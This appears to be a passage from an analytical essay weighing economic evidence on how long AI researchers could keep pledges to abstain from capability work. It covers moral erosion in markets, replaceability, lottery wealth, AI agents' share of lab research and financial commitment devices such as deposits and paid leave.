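In the best-known experiment on morals and markets, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) gave German students a choice between taking €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse that a laboratory no longer needed. Of the students who decided alone, 45.9 per cent took the money. When groups of buyers and sellers bargained over the mice, 75.9 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, and one of their explanations was that a trader can tell herself that somebody else will make the deal if she doesn't.

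Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment and got the same main effect, but they doubted the explanation because the traders had faced the choice repeatedly, while the students who decided alone had faced it only once. They added treatments that separated the effect of repetition from that of market interaction. They attributed the erosion to repeated play and found no evidence that market interaction caused it.

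That should worry a pledger more than the original conclusion would, because repeated offers are harder to avoid than haggling. The Zurich experiments are a little more reassuring about repetition, since the gap between the scrupulous students and the others did not narrow significantly over 15 rounds in the first experiment or 12 in the second. In the second, both groups lowered their wage requests in the early rounds, and the requests then levelled off. Wages for harmless jobs fell too, so some of the decline was probably students learning how the market worked.

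Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. They compared situations in which a refusal stopped a selfish act with situations in which another participant could step in and do it. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that participants did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the act as immoral. Where there was no norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another person could take their place.

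The abstract of the published version is more cautious, saying that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse. Other experiments support this, with an exception. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a conference abstract on socially responsible buying, reviews this research and finds that the excuse depends heavily on social norms and on whether people think their own choice decides the outcome. It also cites an experiment in which people could trade many units, where moral standards eroded completely and the excuse explained all of the erosion. The market for AI researchers may be more like that experiment, since it has many posts and many candidates.

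### What a norm against capability work might change

AI research has no clear norm against capability work. Senior safety staff who think the work could kill everyone share offices with the people who do it. *Pacing the Frontier* asked its signers to give up nothing, and by an early count about 4 per cent of staff across the companies had signed it. Many researchers think their work will do a great deal of good. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, people find it easiest in these conditions to say that someone else would do the job anyway.

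In the earlier illustration, accepting the replaceability argument cut a researcher's chance of keeping a pledge for three years from 58 to 6 per cent. A norm that made researchers ashamed to use that excuse might prevent most of that fall.

A norm would also raise the offers pledgers receive, because work that people consider shameful pays more. At the top of the Swiss range, offers would rise by about 15 per cent for each standard deviation of added disapproval, which would lower the pledger's chance of keeping her pledge for three years from 58 to 52 per cent. That drop is small compared with the effect the excuse can have. But the premium might be larger in AI, because few people have the skills and laboratories can afford to pay them much more.

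Experimenters can use an existing norm, such as the one against lying, but AI researchers would have to create a norm against advancing capabilities. The American physicists who refused "Star Wars" money had the beginnings of such a norm in departments where most professors had signed the pledge. Among AI researchers, a norm is more likely to form around an act that everybody can recognise, such as training a model above a given size without an outside safety review, than around capability work in general. It might hold in a university but fail in an AI laboratory, where colleagues would disapprove of anyone who stopped doing the work.

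### What sudden wealth does

Wealth could protect a pledge, as the earlier model suggested, by making each new offer less tempting. Lotteries are a good way to study this because they hand out money at random. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist, Matthew Notowidigdo and Robert Östling (2017) matched Swedish lottery players with official records of their earnings. Winners cut back their work modestly, starting at once and continuing for years. Their annual earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, or roughly $1,100 for a prize of $100,000. The response was similar across sexes, ages and levels of education. American winners reacted more strongly in a later study by Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, earning a little over $2 less a year for every $100 won.

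Moving from a laboratory to a nonprofit is also a way of earning less, and in the worked example it costs $2.3 million a year. At the Swedish rate, the average winner would give up that much only after a windfall of more than $200 million, and at the American rate after about $100 million. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the prizes in the Swedish study, most of which were worth a few hundred thousand dollars or less. It also assumes that a researcher who fears her own work would respond like a lottery winner who merely wants more free time. The lottery studies suggest that wealth alone would not make most researchers leave a laboratory, but they don't show how it affects people who already want to leave.

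In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein studied a situation closer to Anthropic's. He compared American companies that listed on the stock market with others that filed to list and then withdrew, using swings in share prices after the filing to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. Inventors at the companies that listed were more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. This suggests that listing makes it harder for a company to keep its staff. But Bernstein could identify leavers mainly when they patented something at another company, so his study provides little evidence about people who stop working in their field.

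Anthropic's listing probably frees some people and holds others. Suppose a researcher has S in vested shares and savings, and U in shares that have yet to vest. Using the earlier assumption about the value of extra money, she stays if

ln((S + U)/S) > V,

where V is again the strength of her objection to the work. Take an early employee with $30 million vested and $10 million unvested (these figures are illustrative). Staying would increase her wealth by a third, so an objection of V = 0.3 is enough to make her leave. A recent hire with savings of $0.5 million and $16 million unvested would multiply her wealth by 33 if she stayed. She would leave only if V were above 3.5, almost twice as strong as the objection of the researcher who would hold out for a sixfold gain.

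After three years, three-quarters of the recent hire's shares have vested. She has $12.5 million, with $4 million still to vest, and is about as free to leave as the early employee. The listing therefore keeps most newer staff at the company until their shares vest, and more than four-fifths of Anthropic's staff joined after 2024. The company can keep them longer by granting more shares each year. It is too soon to measure the listing's effect on departures, because most staff could sell no more than a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

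### Staying, moving and refusing

The most useful figures on retention at AI laboratories are already old. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of its staff for at least two years after hiring them, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. At a constant annual rate, Anthropic lost about 11 per cent of its staff a year and OpenAI about 18 per cent. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

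SignalFire gathered these figures before Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025 and long before Anthropic's listing, so current rates could be quite different. The figures also measure only whether people stay at a company. A pretraining researcher who stayed at Anthropic for two years counts as retained and one who left to do the same work at a rival counts as lost, though both kept making models more powerful.

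When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety had taken second place to products. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) described his new job as almost identical to his old one and suggested that a company's commitment to safety might become an important factor in recruitment, at a time when experienced researchers were reportedly getting packages of up to $10 million. If so, researchers may change laboratories because of their convictions, but this helps whichever laboratory looks most responsible to hire. Leike led safety research, so his new job would not have broken a pledge against capability work, though it would have broken one against working at any frontier laboratory.

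Reports of people turning down huge offers need the same care. In July 2025 Dario Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had rejected Meta's offers and that some would not even talk to Mark Zuckerberg. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because few Anthropic staff were reported to have moved. Those who refused kept their jobs at a frontier laboratory and their shares, which later rose so much that refusing Meta may have been the better choice financially as well.

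One refusal is rare evidence of the lowest pay someone would accept. According to The New York Times, the start-up founder who joined Meta on a $250 million package had first turned down about $125 million. Zuckerberg then met him and roughly doubled the offer. If only money mattered to him, the least he would have accepted was somewhere between the two figures, but the meeting may also have changed his mind about the job.

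| Who | What they turned down or left | What they did next | Did they give up capability work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff approached by Meta, 2025 | Meta's offers | Stayed at Anthropic | No, if they were doing it |
| Start-up founder, 2025 | Meta's first offer | Accepted a larger one | No |
| Andrew Tulloch, 2025 | Meta's first offer | Joined Meta, then left for Anthropic | No |
| Jan Leike, 2024 | His post at OpenAI | Led safety research at Anthropic | He was already doing safety research |
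| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | His post at Anthropic | Campaigned for a slowdown | Yes, so far |

Of these cases, only Coxon's involves someone leaving capability work, and he left before any large offer to return had become public. The others show that researchers will refuse a lot of money from a company they dislike when another laboratory is willing to employ them. Someone who keeps a pledge not to advance capabilities has to refuse every laboratory, including the one she trusts most. Lazzaro notes that Anthropic was started by people who left OpenAI in 2020 because they thought it was putting commerce before safety, and they then built one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

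## Evidence on how much is lost when one researcher leaves

Unlike the Zurich students, who knew whether someone else would do the harmful job if they refused it, an AI researcher who gives up capability work has to guess. The loss that matters is the part of her contribution that replacements do not make up for.

### Deriving the labour-market estimate

The formula d/(d + s), used earlier for the share of a post that disappears when one person withdraws, assumes that pay adjusts until there are as many jobs as willing workers. Here d is the percentage by which the number of jobs shrinks when pay rises by 1 per cent, and s is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows.

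Suppose that E people do capability work and one of them leaves for good. At the old pay only E − 1 people are willing to work, but the laboratories still want E, so they raise their offers. If pay rises by x per cent, the number of willing workers becomes

E − 1 + sxE/100,

and the number of jobs becomes

E − dxE/100.

The two are equal when xE/100 = 1/(d + s), so employment ends up lower by d/(d + s) of a job. Economists use similar reasoning to predict what happens when immigrants join a labour market, as in Angrist's (2017) lecture notes, *Comparative Statics for Immigration*.

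With d at 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, one departure removes 25 per cent of a job if s is 1.5 and 71 per cent if s is 0.2. Both figures could apply to the same market at different times. Few people can train a large model today, so higher pay might attract very few new people in the first year. After several years, more students would have learned the skills, and the loss from one departure would shrink.

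*What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (O'Keeffe-O'Dononvan, 2014), an 80,000 Hours article, applied this model to career choice. If supply and demand respond equally to pay, employment falls by half a job for each person who withdraws. If a regulator fixes the number of posts, as with training places for British barristers, employment hardly falls at all. The model breaks down in very specialised work, where an employer may hire everyone who is good enough, so each refusal leaves it nearly one worker short. The article found no usable estimates of d and s for most industries, and none seem to exist for AI research.

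A laboratory's experience of filling vacancies is a poor guide to these values, because the laboratory may be hiring from a rival that then has a vacancy of its own, as in the chain of replacements described earlier.

### Adding the quality of the replacement

The formula counts jobs and treats everyone as equally good. Suppose that a replacement does a fraction q of the departing researcher's work. He may also have been helping to advance AI in his old job, for example by publishing ideas at a university that laboratories then used. If that was worth a fraction h of her work, the net loss is

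1 − (q − h) × s/(d + s).

The table uses d = 0.5 throughout, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Assumptions about the replacement | Net loss if s = 1.5 | Net loss if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the person who left | 25% | 71% |
| 80% as good | 40% | 77% |
| 80% as good, and was already contributing 20% as much elsewhere | 55% | 83% |

The loss depends heavily on the quality of replacements when they are easy to find, but comes mostly from work that nobody takes over when they are scarce. The formula may overstate the loss from abandoned work, because a short-staffed laboratory will probably drop its least promising project, which could be worth less than the one she was working on.

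### Scientists who died, fled or arrived

Nobody has measured q for AI researchers, but economists have studied other scientists who left or arrived for reasons unrelated to their research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (*Superstar Extinction*, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists in America who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They compared these scientists' coauthors with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. After a death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

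The average star who died had 47 coauthors, and their combined loss of output was about what two to four of them would have produced. Coauthors who worked on similar ideas lost more than those on less related topics, while close and recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. A laboratory that loses its best pretraining researcher may likewise get less from her colleagues, even after it fills her post. But the stars came from roughly the top 5 per cent of their profession, so their deaths are weak evidence about the loss of an ordinary engineer. A researcher who resigns can also talk to her former colleagues, within the limits of her confidentiality agreement.

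Azoulay and other co-authors later studied how the early deaths of 452 eminent scientists affected their whole fields, as Inside Higher Ed describes. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, but outsiders published about 8 per cent more, and within roughly five years they had made up the difference. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This is good evidence for the replaceability argument at the level of a field. Outsiders might find it harder to fill a gap at the AI frontier, where they would need thousands of chips and knowledge that the laboratories keep secret.

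The economist Fabian Waldinger studied Nazi Germany's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, in which universities lost nearly a fifth of their mathematicians. In a 2012 paper he found that colleagues who stayed in the same department published about as much as before, even after losing outstanding scientists. In 2016 he compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of losing 10 per cent of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less decades later.

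The two papers are consistent if the departments lost mainly the dismissed scientists' own work and never found equally good replacements. This suggests that a laboratory can take longer to rebuild its talent than its equipment. But German universities under the Nazis could not recruit freely from abroad, and 1930s physics needed much less equipment than frontier AI does.

Arrivals can also provide evidence on replaceability, because if a newcomer adds little to total output, little would probably have been lost without him. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union around the time of its collapse, and about a third settled in the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics as the newcomers published less after they arrived, and that more of them moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing.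 The newcomers' papers filled the gap, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total. Universities had a limited number of posts, so a mathematician who got one often kept another out, much as in a market where d is close to zero.

Industry seems to have more room for additional researchers. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger reported in 2014 that American inventors' patents rose by 31 per cent in the fields of Jewish chemists who had fled Germany. AI laboratories probably resemble the chemical industry more than mathematics departments in this respect, since Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in under two years. A company growing that fast might have hired both the pledger and her replacement, in which case her refusal leaves it with nearly one fewer researcher. The loss would be smaller if its researchers were already competing for computing power, as the mathematicians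 competed for posts.

### Laboratories that lost senior staff

Several AI laboratories have lost many senior people, though never for reasons as unrelated to the work as a sudden death. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023 after losing its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, and the others who founded Anthropic. In 2024 it lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer, and Meta's hiring campaign followed in 2025.

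OpenAI did not visibly slow down after the 2025 departures. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article, OpenAI calculates that its progress on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, puts the trend at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI was hiring quickly and buying more chips over this period, so it might have advanced faster if those people had stayed.

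Meta's experience better fits the idea that departures slow a laboratory. By May 2025 only three of the 14 people who wrote its first paper on Llama, its family of language models, still worked there, and the Llama 4 models it had released in April disappointed many developers. But good researchers also leave projects that are going badly, so the departures may not have caused the disappointing results. Meta then spent heavily on new staff, and by May 2026 its best model was only five points behind OpenAI's on the index.

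In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its staff of about 70. Inflection then stopped competing at the frontier and turned to selling AI to businesses. Its former researchers kept building models at Microsoft, so the departures ended one company's frontier research without removing many people from the field. Most of the well-known people who left OpenAI and Meta also joined or founded other AI companies. None of these cases shows what would happen if as many people stopped capability work altogether.

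### Researchers and chips

Laboratories may cope with such losses partly because researchers are only one of their inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each input matters from what companies spend on it. A company that gets the most research for its money divides its budget so that an extra dollar would add the same amount of research whichever input it was spent on. A 1 per cent rise in the number of researchers then increases research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by their share of the research budget. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models.

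When one researcher leaves a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 equally good researchers and is not replaced, research effort falls by about 0.03 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration implies that algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing a developer needs to reach a given capability, would eventually be lower by the same proportion than if she had stayed. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so the laboratory would end up less than three hours behind. If replacements made up for 60 per cent of her work, the delay would be about an hour.

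By the same arithmetic, the departure of 100 of the 1,000 researchers would delay the laboratory by about 12 days. Losing one star who is paid 50 times the average, and is worth it, would delay it by about five days. A researcher may find it hard to give up millions of dollars for a delay of a few hours, but this method leaves out much of what a star contributes. The deaths of the life scientists suggest that some of a star's value shows up in other people's work, which pay may not reflect. The one-third share is also out of date, and the laboratories don't publish a current figure.

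The calculation works best for small changes. When many people leave, the effect depends on how easily chips can replace them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far companies shift from one input to the other when their relative prices change. Chips can replace people fairly easily if the elasticity is well above 1, but if it is zero, each researcher needs a fixed number of chips and extra chips are useless without extra people. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

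Over that period chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories used many more of them per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58. But models were also growing, so a single experiment near the size of the largest models needed more and more chips. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a laboratory could run, instead of how many chips it had, the elasticity was about zero.

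These two estimates imply very different effects from a walkout. If researchers make up a third of research spending and half of them leave, research effort falls by about 18 per cent with an elasticity of 2.58, but can fall by as much as half with an elasticity of zero. If a laboratory is already short of chips, however, an elasticity of zero means the first few departures may not reduce its research effort at all, because researchers were waiting for their turn to run experiments.

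Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both results. They had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 R&D computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. The size of this ratio does not affect the results, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the years. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive.

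A rougher estimate comes from a survey in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November. The company asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. If those two losses are equally bad, and staff and computing power are the only inputs besides the agents, staff account for about 41 per cent of a team's research effort and computing power for about 59 per cent. The 41 per cent is fairly close to the one-third share, though the questions were hypothetical and people may not know how well they would manage without colleagues.

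Laboratories can also move chips from one project to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, because of evidence about its hacking skills. According to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (6 September 2026), computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent the following week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of what Astra had lost. A laboratory whose researchers refused to work on one model could move its chips in the same way, so a pledge naming a single model would probably slow the laboratory much less than one covering all capability work.

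### How much AI research AI systems now do

A laboratory could also replace a departing researcher with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Since September 2026 the two largest American AI start-ups have published figures on how much research their agents do.

| Company and date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | AI research and development that its model, Claude, "leads" | 26% |
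| Anthropic, August | Hours that interactive agents worked for each hour their human handlers worked | 6 |
| OpenAI, mid-August | Agent workdays of eight hours for each human workday in research | 3.1 |
| OpenAI, October | Tasks of two to four hours that agents finished alone | 46% (23% in March) |
| OpenAI, October | Tasks of four to eight hours that agents finished alone | 35% (13% in March) |

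The companies measured all of this themselves. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's first figure, which is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. That share was under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded, and warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in the tasks researchers hand over.

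People still make most of the important decisions. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work* (2026). At OpenAI, agents succeeded alone in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models. High-level planning was a tiny fraction of their output. In the six months to July, a person had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded.

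Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had supplied key insights. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. This suggests that one engineer's refusal to advance capabilities would matter less than she might hope, though 28 answers from people who build the product are weak evidence.

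Anthropic gave METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data and staff between 12 August and 29 October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On those figures, AI's help accounted for close to two-fifths of Anthropic's current pace.

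METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It relied on an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

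OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect on progress. Its agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October, while its progress on the capability index has been only about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's trend. Agents' hours may count for little when they wait for chips or for people. At Anthropic, agents spend about 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

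### Why a pledge may do most if kept early

If laboratories need people less each year, a researcher's refusal delays them less each year too. If, for illustration, the delay she causes shrinks by 40 per cent a year, her first year of refusing would cause 40 per cent of the total delay from a lifelong pledge, and her first three years would cause 78 per cent. A three-year pledge that starts two years from now would cause about a third as much delay as one that starts today.

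This makes a pledge that may not last more useful than it seems. In the model of repeated offers, the researcher had a 58 per cent chance of keeping her pledge for three years and a 17 per cent chance of keeping it for ten, but she would have done most of the good she could by the end of the third year. It also weakens the case for waiting until shares vest, because a refusal would count most during those months.

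Human work may not lose importance so smoothly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)*, a theoretical paper, treats research as tasks that depend on one another, and AI takes over more of them as it improves. The tasks that still need a person limit everything else, and the people who can do them may become more valuable. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the main bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet keep accelerating its own development without more people and chips. For that to happen in their model, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive, and they estimate the recent gain at no more than about 9 per cent.

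The best time to refuse may therefore depend on the job. Engineers who launch and monitor training runs already compete with AI agents, and so do beginners, whose share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27 to 9 per cent, according to Business Today. A senior researcher who chooses which ideas to test may be harder to replace next year than she is now, and her refusal could matter most just before agents learn to make those choices too. Nobody knows when that will be. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers said he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

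## Evidence on whether financial support makes restraint last

If laboratories depend less on human researchers each year, a restraint pledge does most of its good in the first few years. A funder would want to know whether money can help researchers keep their pledges for that long. No known trial has tested this with AI researchers. Economists have tested similar support on law students, new graduates and smokers, with sums far smaller than laboratories offer. At least one AI company has paid departing staff not to join its rivals.

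### Law students and public interest jobs

New York University's law school wanted more of its graduates to go into public interest law, which includes legal aid and charity work and pays much less than commercial practice. *Educational debt burden and career choice* (Field, 2009) describes an experiment in which the school awarded two kinds of financial aid by lottery to a group of admitted applicants. Some students had to borrow their tuition, and the school promised to repay the loan if they worked in public interest law. For the others, the school covered tuition from the start, but they had to reimburse it if they took a different kind of job.

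The two packages had the same monetary value. Under either one, a graduate who went into public interest law owed nothing, and a graduate who joined a commercial firm paid for her own education. Yet the students with free tuition took public interest jobs about a third more often than those with loans. When the school announced the lottery results before students had decided whether to enrol, those offered free tuition were also twice as likely to come. Field attributes these differences to people's dislike of being in debt, even when they expect someone else to pay it off.

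A funder could offer an AI researcher the equivalent of free tuition by paying her living costs now and asking for the money back if she returned to capability work. The equivalent of the loan would be for her to live on credit until the funder reimbursed her. Both arrangements would cost the funder the same, but Field's result suggests that more people would keep their pledge if the money came first. A laboratory could still offset the repayment by adding it to its offer. If she owed the funder $800,000, an offer of $5.8 million would leave her as well off as an offer of $5 million without the debt.

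Every student in the experiment received support, so the experiment shows which form of support works better, but not how many students would have chosen public interest law without any. They were also turning down tens of thousands of dollars a year in extra salary, not millions.

### Graduates without loans

Rothstein and Rouse (2007), in *Constrained After College*, studied a wealthy, highly selective university that they don't name. In 1998 it began replacing loans with grants for new students from low-income families, and in 2001 it extended the policy to everyone on financial aid. Students kept the grants whatever career they chose. Among students who needed aid, average debt at graduation fell from more than $15,000 in the class of 1999 to $4,000 in the class of 2006.

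Rothstein and Rouse used records of 8,641 students to compare those whose families could contribute about the same amount but who attended under different financial aid rules. They accounted for changes in the job market by looking at students without aid. Debt led graduates to choose substantially better-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest jobs, especially in education.

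Standard economic theory predicts almost no effect, because a typical graduate's debt is a little over 1 per cent of her lifetime earnings. Rothstein and Rouse think the likeliest reason for the effect is that new graduates can't easily borrow against their future pay. A loan repayment matters a great deal to someone with a small salary and no savings. A modest sum from a backer might therefore change a doctoral student's choice if it arrived when she was short of cash.

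Rothstein and Rouse also found some evidence that debt makes graduates more likely to break promises. Students could pledge a donation to the university before graduating, and debt seemed to reduce what they later gave by more than it reduced what they had pledged. Rothstein and Rouse warn that the estimates are imprecise, and the published version, *Constrained after college* (2011), still calls this evidence suggestive. If the finding is right, the students had failed to foresee how tight money would be after they left. A doctoral student who signs a restraint pledge could make the same mistake, and a funder could guard against it by paying her for the first year or two after she graduates.

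The reform seems to have had less influence on the best-paid careers. *Does Debt Affect Career Choice?*, from Higher Education Strategy Associates, reports that most of the movement at the university, which it takes to be Princeton, was from lower-paid private jobs into nonprofits, and that no fewer graduates went into investment banking and consulting. Frontier laboratories are much more like investment banks than like those lower-paid employers. The article also doubts that a study of one elite university applies to students elsewhere. In its own survey, students with loans cared no more about earnings than students without them, though none of those students had yet had to live on a salary while repaying a loan.

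### Smokers who staked their own money

A pledger could also forfeit her own money if she broke her pledge. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested this kind of penalty on smokers in the southern Philippines. Staff from a local bank found smokers on the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that they could put money into but not withdraw from for six months. Account holders who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back without interest. If they failed or missed the test, the bank gave the money to charity.

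Of those who received the offer, only 83 people, or 11 per cent, signed up, although nearly three-quarters said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives. The signers deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. At six months, 29 of them passed the test and 54 lost their money. The bank tested everyone again at twelve months, with little warning and no deposits at stake. Fourteen of the 29 who had passed the first test passed this one, as did seven of the 54 who had failed.

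Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass the test at twelve months than a control group, of whom 9 to 15 per cent passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the people the bank could not test. Giné and colleagues conclude that the contract helped people stop smoking for good.

The counts are a reason for some caution. Only 21 of the 83 signers passed the final test. Even if all 21 would have kept smoking without the contract, they would account for an effect of only 2.7 percentage points among the 781 people offered it, which is less than the lowest estimate. The rest of the effect must have come from chance, or from people who declined the offer and stopped anyway. Karlan was also president of a company that offered similar contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

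The contract mostly attracted people who expected to succeed. Among those who signed, 74 per cent had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who declined, yet two-thirds of the signers failed. An AI researcher who deposits money behind her pledge therefore shows that she expects to keep it, but she may be wrong. The bank's staff visited most signers every week to collect deposits. When smokers had to go to a branch instead, only 4 per cent signed up. The visits may also have helped people quit, so the results do not separate the effect of the money from that of being checked on.

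Three years later, researchers interviewed three people who had passed the six-month test. Two still did not smoke, but both believed they would eventually have quit without the account. The third worked in a bar where customers and colleagues constantly offered her free cigarettes. She refused them while her savings were at risk and did not smoke for a year, but then started again. Three interviews are weak evidence, but she was in much the same position as a pledger whom recruiters keep calling after her deposit has been returned.

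A researcher's deposit would have to be much larger to matter. If a laboratory offers her $10 million, losing $100,000 makes little difference, and the laboratory could reimburse her. A deposit might work better for the people who became rich in Anthropic's listing, who could stake several million dollars without a funder's money.

### A paid year away from rivals

The paid leave that Google DeepMind required of some departing British staff comes closest to an AI company paying researchers to abstain from AI work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the leave lasted six months for some people who worked on Gemini and a year for some senior researchers. Google said it used such terms selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind and was working at Microsoft, wrote that people at DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about how to escape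 these terms.

It is unclear whether Google still uses the same terms. British courts will enforce this kind of clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. The British government published options for restricting such clauses in November 2025.

The arrangement has one great advantage over a scheme for volunteers. It mainly affects people who want to join a rival, so they would otherwise have spent nearly every month of their absence on capability work. But the company was protecting its own lead. It had no objection to capability work by its own staff, and a leaver could presumably join a rival on the day the restriction ended. The terms show that a legal duty combined with full pay can keep a researcher out of a competitor's lab for a year, but not whether she would stay out once both had ended.

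Google evidently thought that keeping some people away from rivals was worth up to a year's pay. That supports the claim that they are hard to replace, although part of their value to a rival would be their knowledge of Google's unreleased work, which soon goes out of date. A charity that copied the arrangement would probably find it harder to enforce. Because it has no business to protect, a court might not stop the researcher from taking the job, and the charity could then only stop paying her or ask for its money back.

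### Two giving pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away shares. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company's prospectus describes the founders' pledges of 80 per cent of their equity as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Few technology executives have given away their whole fortunes, according to Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL.

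Anthropic adds its own shares to what its staff give, an incentive that the founders' pledge lacks. Mint reports that employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic gives three shares for each one they pledge. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter and receive a one-for-one match. About half of the staff take part. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, their pledges are worth about $23 billion and Anthropic's match $53 billion.

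Those two totals imply that about two-thirds of the pledged shares, by value, qualified for the three-for-one match. Employees hired before the cut-off make up less than a fifth of the present workforce. They also own much more stock, have had longer to vest it and can pledge twice the proportion, so the totals don't show that the bigger match made them more generous. In a large experiment, Dean Karlan and John List wrote to about 50,000 past donors to an American charity and reported in 2007 that a matching offer increased giving, but that a three-for-one match did no better than one-for-one. Those donors gave small sums, so the result might not hold for people giving away millions.

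Journalists have not reported whether an employee can withdraw her pledge, or whether she keeps the match if she resigns before handing over the shares. Under American tax law, a donor cannot take back a gift once it has reached a donor-advised fund, an account from which she recommends grants to charities. Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, much of the $23 billion consists of promises, like the founders' pledge.

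In a few years it should be possible to compare how much of their pledges Anthropic's staff and founders have each fulfilled. If the staff give what they promised and the founders don't, the match will be one possible reason, but there are only seven founders, they are far richer, and their shares are locked up for longer. The comparison would also be weak evidence about pledges to abstain from capability work, because a donor gives the shares once and can't take them back, whereas a researcher has to refuse again whenever someone makes her an offer. Anthropic's employees can also keep their donation pledges while doing capability work, and the charities benefit if that work succeeds.

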